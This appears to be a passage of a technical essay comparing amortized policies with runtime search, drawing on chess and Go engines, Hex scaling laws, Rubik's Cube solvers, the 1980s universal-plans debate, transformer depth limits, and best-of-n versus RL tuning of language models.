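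Only cloning, or playing from a prior, avoids comparing candidate moves at runtime. The state-value and action-value players score every legal move and choose the best. The state-value player generates the position that follows each move, which makes it a search one move deep. The action-value player is closer to the Q-learning systems that Millidge counts as amortized. Neither considers the opponent's replies. People in the field call all three methods "searchless", which is reasonable for chess, where a real search visits hundreds or millions of positions. The programs that use a single pass provide the purest evidence for the strong claim.

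*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes one-step search with a value network as still better at choosing moves than policy networks, as it was in AlphaZero's day. But one-step search can take as long as a deeper search. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source recreation of AlphaZero, took about 4 milliseconds per move with its policy network alone, 117 when it evaluated the legal moves one after another, and 116 when it ran a full search of 400 simulations.

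### The tournament

Ruoss and colleagues had these programs play 400 games against each other in every pairing, and also set them 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Program | How it picks a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | prior only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | best value after one move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | prior only | 2292 | 88.6% |
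| Leela | best value after one move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss, 9M parameters | best action value | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss, 136M parameters | best action value | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Ruoss, 270M parameters | best action value | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | search, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

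With 400 simulations of search, AlphaZero is rated 693 Elo points above its policy network alone. By the Elo formula, the searching version should score about 98% against the policy network. For Leela, the difference is 566 points, which gives an expected score of about 96%. The 270M-parameter network is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, so it should score about 9% against that version.

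Networks playing without a full search do much better when compared with a different program that searches than with their own searching versions. Leela with a one-move comparison is only 52 points below AlphaZero with a full search. So a good enough network can replace most of the searching that a weaker network needed, though it would still gain a great deal from searching.

Memorization can't explain these results. Almost every chess game soon reaches positions nobody has played before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Yudkowsky describes a choice between a stored answer and a fresh search, which leaves out systems like these networks.

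The 270M network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans only, but 2299 against other programs. The games were blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. People resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to play them out to a win. Humans and programs rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. And engines punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

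The paper calls an online blitz rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested such a network in slow games. Their caution is reasonable, since blitz also gives human players little time to calculate, which reduces the advantage they should have over a network that doesn't search.

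### Missed tactics and aimless wins

Strong human players who reviewed the 270M network's games found that most of its losses to engines came from a single tactical blunder. In one game it took a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop after the simple pawn move g4. An ordinary search catches such mistakes by looking a few moves ahead. A policy that blunders on one move in a hundred will still blunder at least once in a third of its 40-move games, and an engine will exploit the blunder nearly every time.

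The errors become more frequent as the winning line gets longer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) introduced a set of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to five moves. Miłosz and colleagues ran a recent Leela network on puzzles of this kind, playing from its prior alone and counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate:

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
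|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network solves a smaller share of longer puzzles partly because they offer more chances to go wrong, and partly because the first move is harder to find when mate is further away. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the remaining puzzle is about as hard as the average puzzle of its length, the network finds the first move in roughly 75% of mates in five (58.0 divided by 77.2), 83% of mates in four and 94% of mates in three.

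When this network failed a puzzle, its second choice was the solution 71% of the time, so a search limited to its top two moves would have included it. A learned preference for safer moves may partly explain these failures. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that such a preference overrode look-ahead in an older Leela network.

Another failure occurs in positions that are already won. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of a percentage. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these reports to 100%, so their network rates a mate in three and a mate in five as equally good. In one game, the 9M network could have mated in three with a knight check but played a different knight check that mated in five. The network doesn't carry a plan over from one move to the next, so it may keep switching between winning plans. This prolongs the game and may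 eventually lead to a draw or a real mistake. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the program with this fix didn't play entirely without search.

A system doesn't have to plan in order to finish what it starts. The driver who reads the table of six towns has no plan but still arrives, because every correct step reduces the minutes left to F. A win percentage doesn't give the same guidance, since it stays at 100 whether or not the program makes progress. The fault is mainly in the value estimate, and a network that predicted the number of moves to mate could choose moves that lower that number. Miłosz and colleagues describe their Leela network, which doesn't have this fix, as already good at finishing won games.

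The networks of Ruoss and colleagues also take only the current board as input, so they can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Their program checks for this separately by looking one move ahead.

The 9M network also played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The rules for moving hardly change, but its rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539. A drop is to be expected, since the network had learned from games with the normal starting position. But the test didn't include an engine that searches, so it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from the lack of search.

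### Ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search

Better training can make up for less search, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one replaces the other. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Hex suited the study because the board can be any size, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9 and so provides a fixed standard.

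Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then varied the search during play from a single node, which is just the network's own answer, to 512 nodes. On the 9×9 board, ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more computation during play at the same strength, and this held down to a single node.

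At first sight that looks like a bargain for training, but it depends on how many moves the program will play. Let training cost T and each searched move cost C. Training ten times as long costs an extra 9T, and each move then costs C/15, which saves 14C/15. The longer training pays for itself after

n = 9T ÷ (14C/15) ≈ 9.6 T/C

moves. If the original training cost as much as a million searched moves, the break-even is at 9.6 million moves.

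A second step of the same kind is much harder to justify. It takes an extra 90T and saves only 14/15 of the small amount of search that is left, so it breaks even after about 1,450 T/C moves, or 1.45 billion in the example. Every further step raises the break-even point 150-fold. Removing the first part of the search is therefore worthwhile for any widely used system, but removing the last part is worthwhile only if the system answers an enormous number of questions or has to answer immediately.

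Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised at how easily computation in one could replace computation in the other. His explanation is that a search has to optimize only for the current position, whereas training has to optimize over the whole distribution of positions. The formulas for direct optimization and amortization show the same contrast.

The rate at which training can replace search may well differ in other games. His best Hex programs already played as well as MoHex, so a network could learn nearly everything there was to know on that board. Chess programs are nowhere near that point, and no one knows at what rate training their networks could replace the last few hundred Elo points that come from search.

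### The networks of 2025 and 2026

The figures from 2024 are now out of date. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present a newer Leela network in *Chessformer*. It has 191 million parameters and represents each of the board's 64 squares separately. They trained it on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 nodes per move. For a new tournament, they fixed the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 270M network at its old value of 2299. The new network reached 2374 using only its prior, with about a fiftieth of the 270M network's computation per move. It reached 2466 with a one-move comparison of values.

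That is practically the same as AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations. The two ratings come from different tournaments with a shared reference point, so a small difference between them would mean little. Still, the best networks now play about as well without considering the opponent's replies as AlphaZero once did with a tree search.

Programs that search have also improved. The same network raised the complete Leela engine's rating by over 100 points, and the engine then won three online tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the engines' ratings on a public list in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. That list uses a different pool of players, so these ratings can't be compared directly with the 2374 figure.

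Braun's small network gives a cleaner picture, since he tested it against the same engine, Stockfish 13, with different amounts of search:

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none (prior only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain comes from the first hundred simulations. Each tenfold increase after that adds less, but even the last one gives a worthwhile gain, and the search still takes less than five seconds per move. His network has only 6.3 million parameters, so a larger one might gain less from search. But Braun also found that a stronger network's lead over a smaller version of itself grew when both searched more deeply, so evidently a good network still matters when a program searches.

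These comparisons may be unfair to the networks. Leela's prior learned to imitate a search, and the moves a search visits most often are not always the best ones to play without searching further. The training games also came from a player that searched, which reaches different positions from one that doesn't. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by having the new Leela network play against itself without search and rewarding it based on the results.

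The best version gained only about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and according to the paper, even that is exaggerated because it was the best of many runs. It scored 52% against the original network over 1,000 games. Training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so a longer attempt could do better, but so far there is little sign that the missing strength was due only to training for the wrong task.

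Training on puzzles alone made the model play worse. The puzzle-trained version solved 96.8% of a large puzzle set, compared with 93.9% for the original, but it lost about 258 Elo points in actual play. Unlike most positions in a game, a puzzle always has a winning move to find, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for games when judging how well a policy replaces search.

Tree search may be less important in training than AlphaZero's design suggests. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained networks without tree search for five board games, including 9×9 Go and a small version of chess. Their network learns action values directly from the results of its own games and changes its policy only a little at a time. Playing without search, it reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents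 after 75 million simulator steps. Gumbel AlphaZero, a version of AlphaZero that uses less computation, needed 300 million. The advantage was largest in 9×9 Go and Hex, where there are many legal moves and tree search takes a lot of computation. With a search of 800 simulations added for the matches, their networks won 77% on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero. Ota and colleagues note that this shows faster learning with limited computation, and that AlphaZero might still end up stronger with thousands of processors.

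## Limits on replacing search with a fixed policy

According to the second premise of the argument about advisers, nobody can store good answers to varied and new questions in advance, so a reliable adviser has to search when asked. The best chess networks answer such questions well without a deep search, but they still blunder sometimes. Whether their performance refutes the premise depends on what "reliable" means.

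### Three meanings of "reliable"

The *amortization gap* is the loss from using a trained network instead of solving each case separately. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured it in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. An encoder's description of an image can be poor because the permitted descriptions are all too simple, or because the encoder fails to find the best of them. The amortization gap is the second kind of loss, and in their experiments it was often the larger of the two.

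For actions, one can write the gap in a situation s as

gap(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, f(s))

where f(s) is the action that the policy recommends. If a policy sends the driver in town A towards B, she needs at least 100 minutes to reach F instead of 95, so the gap is 5 minutes.

Calling a policy reliable could mean that its gap is small on average over situations like those in its training, that its gap is small in every possible situation, or that its gap stays small in situations its training didn't cover. A policy can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, one policy might cost every driver a minute, while another gives perfect directions to 999 drivers out of a thousand and sends the last one 1,000 minutes out of her way. Both have an average gap of one minute. Amortized training minimizes an average over p(s), so it does not favor the first policy over the second.

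### Rubik's Cube

In 2012, Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube as an example of a problem where people can calculate the exact result of any plan but still can't easily find the best plan. It is a good test because the answers are known precisely.

The 2×2×2 cube has about 3.67 million positions, each solvable in at most 11 moves. A laptop can work through all of them in seconds, according to cuberoot.me. If one corner stays fixed, there are nine possible moves, so half a byte can store the best move for a position, and a policy that is optimal in every position fits into two megabytes.

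The standard 3×3×3 cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions. A table that stores one of 18 moves for each position would take up about 27 billion gigabytes. Symmetry reduces the table's size by a factor of about 48, but it is still far too large to store.

People solve the Rubik's Cube by memorizing fixed sequences of moves, each of which puts a few pieces in place without disturbing those already placed. The solver recognizes a pattern and applies the matching sequence without comparing alternatives. *God's Number is 20* (Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues, 2010) reports that methods a person can memorize usually need more than forty moves, although no position requires more than twenty. The method in one early solution booklet took at most around eighty.

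Whether the second premise is true for this puzzle depends on how good an answer must be, which the premise doesn't specify. If any solution to the cube counts as a good answer, the premise is false, because a booklet reliably gives one in every case. But the booklet hardly ever gives the shortest solution, so it isn't reliable if a good answer has to be the shortest.

Yudkowsky wrote that people still couldn't compute the minimum solution to all cubes. This was true of the full set of cubes, but out of date for any particular cube. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, had solved ten randomly scrambled cubes optimally, in 16 to 18 moves each, and by 2010 a good desktop computer could find the shortest solution to a random cube in about three seconds. Rokicki and colleagues used about 35 years of processor time to show that twenty moves are always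 enough, but they didn't find the shortest solution for every position. With their method, that was 500 times slower and would have taken about 17,000 years of processor time.

By their figures, the same desktop computer could solve 3,900 random cubes per second in twenty moves or fewer, but only 0.36 per second in the fewest possible moves. Most cubes need 17 or 18 moves, so the computer did about 10,000 times as much work to save two or three moves.

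### Trading memory for search

Korf's program combines stored answers with search. It looks for a solution of a given length and, if there isn't one, allows one more move and searches again. It abandons a sequence as soon as the moves already made, plus a lower bound on the moves still needed, exceed the current length.

The lower bound comes from three tables. One gives the exact number of moves needed to fix the eight corner pieces, ignoring everything else, and the other two each do the same for six edge pieces. The program uses the largest of the three numbers. The tables took an hour to compute and filled 82 megabytes, and Korf described the computing time as amortized over all the cubes the program would solve. He estimated that solving an 18-move cube with a simpler lower bound would take over 250 years. With the tables, a complete search to that depth would take less than four weeks.

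He also found a simple rule for how far the tables reduce the search. Let n be the number of positions, m the number of table entries, and b the number of sensible moves at each step, about 13.35. A typical cube needs about log_b n moves, and the tables save the program about log_b m of them. The number of positions it has to examine is therefore about

t ≈ b^(log_b n − log_b m) = n / m

For Korf's tables, the rule gives 250 billion positions, and the program examined 353 billion on average. Grumser (2022) generated nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the rule still held for tables a thousand times larger than Korf's.

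Doubling the memory halves the search. A terabyte of tables, at half a byte per entry, would still leave around 20 million positions to examine per cube. The search disappears only when the table has an entry for every position. In practice, a complete table isn't needed. Voltara reported in *vcube optimal solver* that a desktop computer with a 22-gigabyte table solved six random cubes per second. On a larger server, replacing a table of that size with one of 170 gigabytes raised the speed from 9.8 to 55 cubes per second.

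A neural network can replace the tables. In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) scrambled solved cubes at random and trained a network to estimate how many scrambling moves had led to a position. They combined it with beam search, which advances one step at a time and keeps only the W most promising positions. With W at about 262,000, a single network found the shortest solution for 75.4% of 1,000 test cubes, and raising W to about 16.8 million increased this to 97.3%. Results kept improving with a wider beam, even though more training data soon stopped helping.

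In Hex, by contrast, Jones found that training could replace search at a steady rate. One likely reason for the difference is that the network here learned to predict how many random moves led to a position, not how many are needed to solve it. More data improves its estimate of the first number, but that number only approximates the second, so search has to correct the error.

Learned policies do well on the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube without search. *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling* (2024) describes a policy network that solved over 99.4% of 50,000 scrambled cubes. Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a policy to minimize the expected length of its own paths. They proved that a policy which reaches the minimum uses only shortest paths, though a network trained on a finite number of examples may not reach it. Their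 trained policy solved every 2×2×2 cube in the test, but they added a beam search for the 3×3×3 cube.

### The debate about universal plans

Planning researchers had already argued about the second premise in the late 1980s. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed that a planner should prepare a robot's reactions to all the situations it anticipates. Unlike a conventional plan, which leads from one starting point to one goal, a universal plan specifies only the goal, and the robot uses whichever part of the plan fits what happens around it. The table of six towns is a universal plan for getting to F.

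Two years later, Matthew Ginsberg argued against the idea in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately. This excludes table entries whose action is to stop and think.

Ginsberg then counted the possible plans. Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur. It faces 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act, there are 2^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. There are at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g+1) ways to wire up g logic gates with two inputs each. Every circuit carries out at most one plan, so there aren't enough small circuits for all the plans. Working through his formula gives these sizes:

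| Sensors | Situations | Gates that most plans need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | about 15 billion |

Each extra sensor nearly doubles the circuit, and a robot with a camera has far more than forty sensors. Ginsberg expected the same problem in chess. The right move in one position is often wrong in a very similar one, so he saw no reason to think a circuit of reasonable size could hold a good chess policy.

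Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's counting argument is about arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an unimaginably large circuit. Real tasks have structure that makes much smaller circuits possible. Ginsberg himself had noticed that his argument seemed to rule out planning too, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He answered by appealing to the predictability of the environment, but Chapman pointed out that a compact policy can exploit that too.

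Chapman's point defeats the general counting argument. Most functions have no compact description, but this does not show that useful policies lack one, because the functions people need policies for are not picked at random.

Ginsberg's test case was a robot that had to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways, and he thought a universal plan would need an action for each. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its central circuit had 152 gates.

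Blockhead uses visual markers to keep track of a few places in the scene. It marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying, finds another block with the same letter, and moves anything on top of that block to the table. Then it puts the block in place, moves its marker up one block, and repeats. It never represents the arrangement of the other blocks, because that doesn't affect what to do next.

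The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds blocks by their letters and does much of the computation. The markers also give Blockhead a memory, so it isn't a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition. But it shows that a small fixed rule can handle an enormous number of situations without comparing plans. Like the cube booklet, Blockhead doesn't look for the fewest moves. Gupta and Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

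Schoppers and Ginsberg ended their debate closer than their papers' titles suggest. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers described universal plans as stored reactions that save time but use more memory, and said he found both extremes undesirable. Ginsberg wrote that he wouldn't try to argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". He objected only to preparing for everything, so he accepted that a fixed policy can be reliable on average.

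### The book of regulations

Yudkowsky made an argument similar to Ginsberg's in his 2021 conversation with Ngo, who had suggested that a mind might naturally follow rules instead of pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that people write regulations because they don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly, so they work out in advance what the official should do and write that down instead.

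He told Ngo that a simple goal can require complicated behaviour in a complicated world. A rulebook that worked as well as an intelligent official would need a "(physically unmanageable) vast number of rules", each giving the action to take after a particular observation.

The cube example supports his argument if the official has to be perfect, because a table of the best moves would not fit on any existing computer, even though the rules and goal fit on a page. But Chapman's reply also applies to the book. One rule can cover a huge number of observations if it ignores what doesn't matter, and a trained network is more like a set of such rules than a list of separate cases.

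Some problems probably have no compact set of rules that solves every case. Chervov and colleagues note that finding shortest solutions to Rubik's Cubes of any size is NP-hard. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that if circuits of moderate size could solve NP-hard problems in every case, much of complexity theory's hierarchy of problems would collapse, which few experts believe. A compact trained network is a circuit of this kind, however much computation went into its training, so it almost certainly can't give the shortest solution for every large cube. A search can, but it would take impractically long on the hardest ones.

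### When the situation is new

Ginsberg's best example is about novelty. A robot is stacking two blocks while a baby wanders around and keeps moving the first one. If the robot follows a fixed policy, it puts the block back every time. Ginsberg thought he would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice might depend on where the baby was and even whose baby it was.

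He suggested that cognitive behaviour differs from other behaviour in that one can improve it by thinking harder. A fixed policy gives the same answer however much time is available. Chapman admitted that Pengi, the video-game-playing program on which he modelled Blockhead, could not recognise certain kinds of new situation, though he hoped that learning from practice would help.

Millidge argues in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* that a chess program with a tree search needs only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortized one would have to see millions of games. But someone who faces a new disease or a new kind of market has no such rules to search with.

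Nils Nilsson proposed a compromise in the 1980s: a universal plan could include starting to plan as one of its actions. Ginsberg thought this worked but reduced the universal plan to a store of old plans. Language models that can run programs now do much the same thing. *CubeBench* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 received a scrambled cube. It worked out by experiment what each of the six basic moves does, then ran a beam search that kept the 1,500 positions with the fewest misplaced stickers. The search found a four-move solution. GPT-5's learned policy supplied the decision to search and a suitable method, but it didn't supply the solution directly.

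### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A network can also work out only so much in one forward pass. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel, but doesn't add layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) considers transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It proves that a circuit with a constant number of layers can do whatever such a transformer does, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists generally believe that these circuits can't solve certain ordinary problems for inputs of every size, such as deciding whether any route connects two places on a map.

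This theorem concerns only what happens as maps grow without limit. For maps up to any fixed size, a large enough network can contain the answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect network for chess on the usual board. The number of layers also needn't grow quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that depth growing with the logarithm of the input's length is enough.

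A few layers can be enough because each one can double the length of the routes found so far. If one layer represents which towns are one road apart, the next can join pairs of roads into two-road routes, and the one after that can join pairs of those into four-road routes. The four-road route A–C–D–E–F therefore takes two rounds of joining, and twenty rounds are enough for a route of a million roads.

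A model can also get more steps by writing. Each word it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so it can store an intermediate result and continue from there. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the gain depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds little. With linear growth, the model can follow any process with a fixed set of states. With polynomial growth, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, which include finding the quickest route on a map. How much written reasoning helps deployed models has to be measured separately.

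A network may fail to learn a method even if it can represent it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, with practically unlimited examples. Given the right mix of examples, the networks learned a method resembling the doubling above. For each point in the graph, each layer extended the set of points that the network had identified as reachable from it. But larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor having the networks write out intermediate steps solved the problem.

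Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a simpler failure in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their graphs have a central point with several arms of equal length, and the model must write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular arm. The only real decision is which arm to enter. During training, the model sees the correct path so far when it predicts each point, so it learns to continue along an arm it has already entered. It never learns to choose one, and when tested it picks an arm at random.

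The task becomes easy if the model writes the path backwards from the end of the arm, because each step then has only one option. The table of towns was also easier to fill in backwards from F. This failure therefore comes from the model's training and the order in which it had to answer, not from its fixed number of layers.

### Opponents who look for the worst case

Average performance in ordinary situations is no longer informative when someone else chooses the situations. KataGo, an open-source Go program built like AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman.

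The attacker doesn't play Go particularly well. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

More search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of the games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo's search relies on its network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network wrongly rates the ring as safe. Unless the search goes deep enough to reach the capture, it repeats this mistake.

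This weakens the second premise. If a reliable adviser must do well in every case, a fixed policy usually fails, and so does a policy with the usual kind of search added. Korf's program does give a guarantee, because its tables never overestimate the number of moves left, whereas a learned value estimate can overestimate it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions people had constructed to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these protected the program against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring.

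## Language models that answer at once or reason first

Most questions people want advice on lack the exact rules of board games and puzzles. People now bring those questions to large language models, which can answer immediately or write out some reasoning first. Because the same network can do both, researchers can measure how much its answers improve with more computation at runtime.

### How a word predictor learns to give advice

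Training on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one). If a driver asks a base model for the quickest way from A to F, it may continue the text with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

Developers change this by *instruction tuning*, usually in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good replies to many kinds of request, which is behavioural cloning. Then it writes its own replies, a reward r(x, y) scores each reply y to a request x, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward can come from a reward model or, in mathematics, from an automatic check of the answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for both:

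J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(y | x)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the model it started from. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), π_ref is usually the model after the first stage, which already writes fluently and follows instructions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over replies from π. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to replies that were unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

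The best possible policy has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, also use as their starting point:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

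J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π⋆.

Suppose the starting model knows three routes from A to F, and the reward is minus the number of minutes:

| Route | Minutes | Starting model | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–D–F | 120 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| A–C–D–F | 100 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
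| A–C–D–E–F | 95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

With a high β, the fastest route still gets a lower probability than a slightly slower one that the starting model preferred. A route with zero probability in the starting model would stay at zero, however fast it was.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real questions, because it requires scoring every possible reply, as in Karnofsky's loop over all actions. Developers instead train a network to approximate π⋆. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this training is a form of variational inference, the method behind Kingma and Welling's autoencoder, so a tuned language model is an amortized policy in the original sense of the term.

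A model that answers at once starts with the answer, but it can still do some computation while writing a long plan, because a 200-word reply takes a few hundred forward passes.

### Best of sixteen

*Best-of-n sampling* has a similar goal but searches each time someone asks a question. The program draws n replies from the starting model, scores each with the reward and returns the highest-scoring one. This is close to Karnofsky's six-line program, except that it scores a few sampled replies instead of a complete list of actions.

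In the example, best-of-4 returns the three routes with probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, which is close to the best policy for β = 10. Best-of-16 returns the fastest route if at least one of the sixteen samples is that route, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81.

The usual formula for how far best-of-n moves from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this gives

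ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. A divergence of 1.84 nats means that the replies best-of-16 returns are typically about six times as probable under best-of-16 as under the starting model.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the route example the true value is 1.62 nats, and more sampling cannot raise it above ln 10, about 2.30, because the starting model already gives the fastest route a one-in-ten chance. The formula is nearly exact when no single reply is likely, as with long replies that could be worded in many ways.

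Researchers have proved that best-of-n beats a single reply from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward. The limit is 94% for 16 samples, and doubling to 32 samples raises it only to 97%.

Best-of-16 requires generating sixteen replies to every question, while a tuned model needs only one. But Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n won more comparisons than reinforcement learning did for the same divergence from the original model. Developers can also train a model on replies chosen by best-of-n, as Meta did for Llama 2.

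### What models can solve without writing anything down

Chess provides an early example, now dated. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, by giving it the moves of a game as text and having it supply the next one. It reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy network did without search. These results are impressive for a model not built for chess, though far below those of their own 270M network. They left out GPT-4, a stronger model in most respects, because it had struggled to finish games without making illegal moves.

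Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. The model solved 45% when it had to begin its response with the numerical answer, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning first.

Repeating the problem five times in the prompt raised the first figure to 51%, as did adding irrelevant filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler adds room for parallel computation but no layers, which may be why it helped much less than written steps. With the problem repeated, Opus 4.5 could count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (eight).

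Greenblatt had to put together a new problem set because Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without reasoning on the well-known ones. It did as well on the hard problems in those sets as on the easy ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. So high scores on public tests without reasoning are weak evidence of what a model can compute in a single step.

A second problem with many of these comparisons is that models often reason even when they are meant to answer at once. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. They then told 29 open models not to show any working "under any circumstances", but the models still wrote long answers a third of the time.

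To get truly direct answers, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off 16 tokens later. The choice made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, even though its reasoning mode was off throughout. The figures are percentage points gained from written reasoning:

| Questions | Compared with requested direct answers | Compared with forced direct answers |
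|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| Logic and language | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Even 16 points may be too low for competition mathematics, since those problems come from one of the sets Greenblatt rejected as memorized. Forcing the answer also has a drawback, because some models behave oddly when someone else has written the start of their reply.

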